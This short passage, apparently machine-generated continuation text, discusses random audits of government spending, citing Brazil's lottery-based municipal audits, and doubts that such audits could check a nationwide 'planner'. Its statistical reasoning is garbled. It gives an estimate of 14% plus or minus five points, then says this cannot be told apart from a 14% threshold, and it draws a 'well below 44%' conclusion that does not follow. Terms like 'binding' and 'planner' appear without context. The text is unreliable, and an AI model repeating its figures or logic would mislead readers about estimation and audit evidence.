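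Random audits could help estimate the chance of diversion. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. If auditors examined 185 randomly chosen agencies and found diversion in 14% of them, the true rate would probably be within five points of that. They couldn't tell whether it was above or below the 14% threshold, but they could say it was well below 44%. The case for binding would then depend mainly on how easily rulers could corrupt the evidence of people's preferences.

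Audits like these would reveal much less about a planner that ran a whole country. There are only about 200 national governments, and the ones most likely to misuse a planner are probably the least likely to let auditors in.
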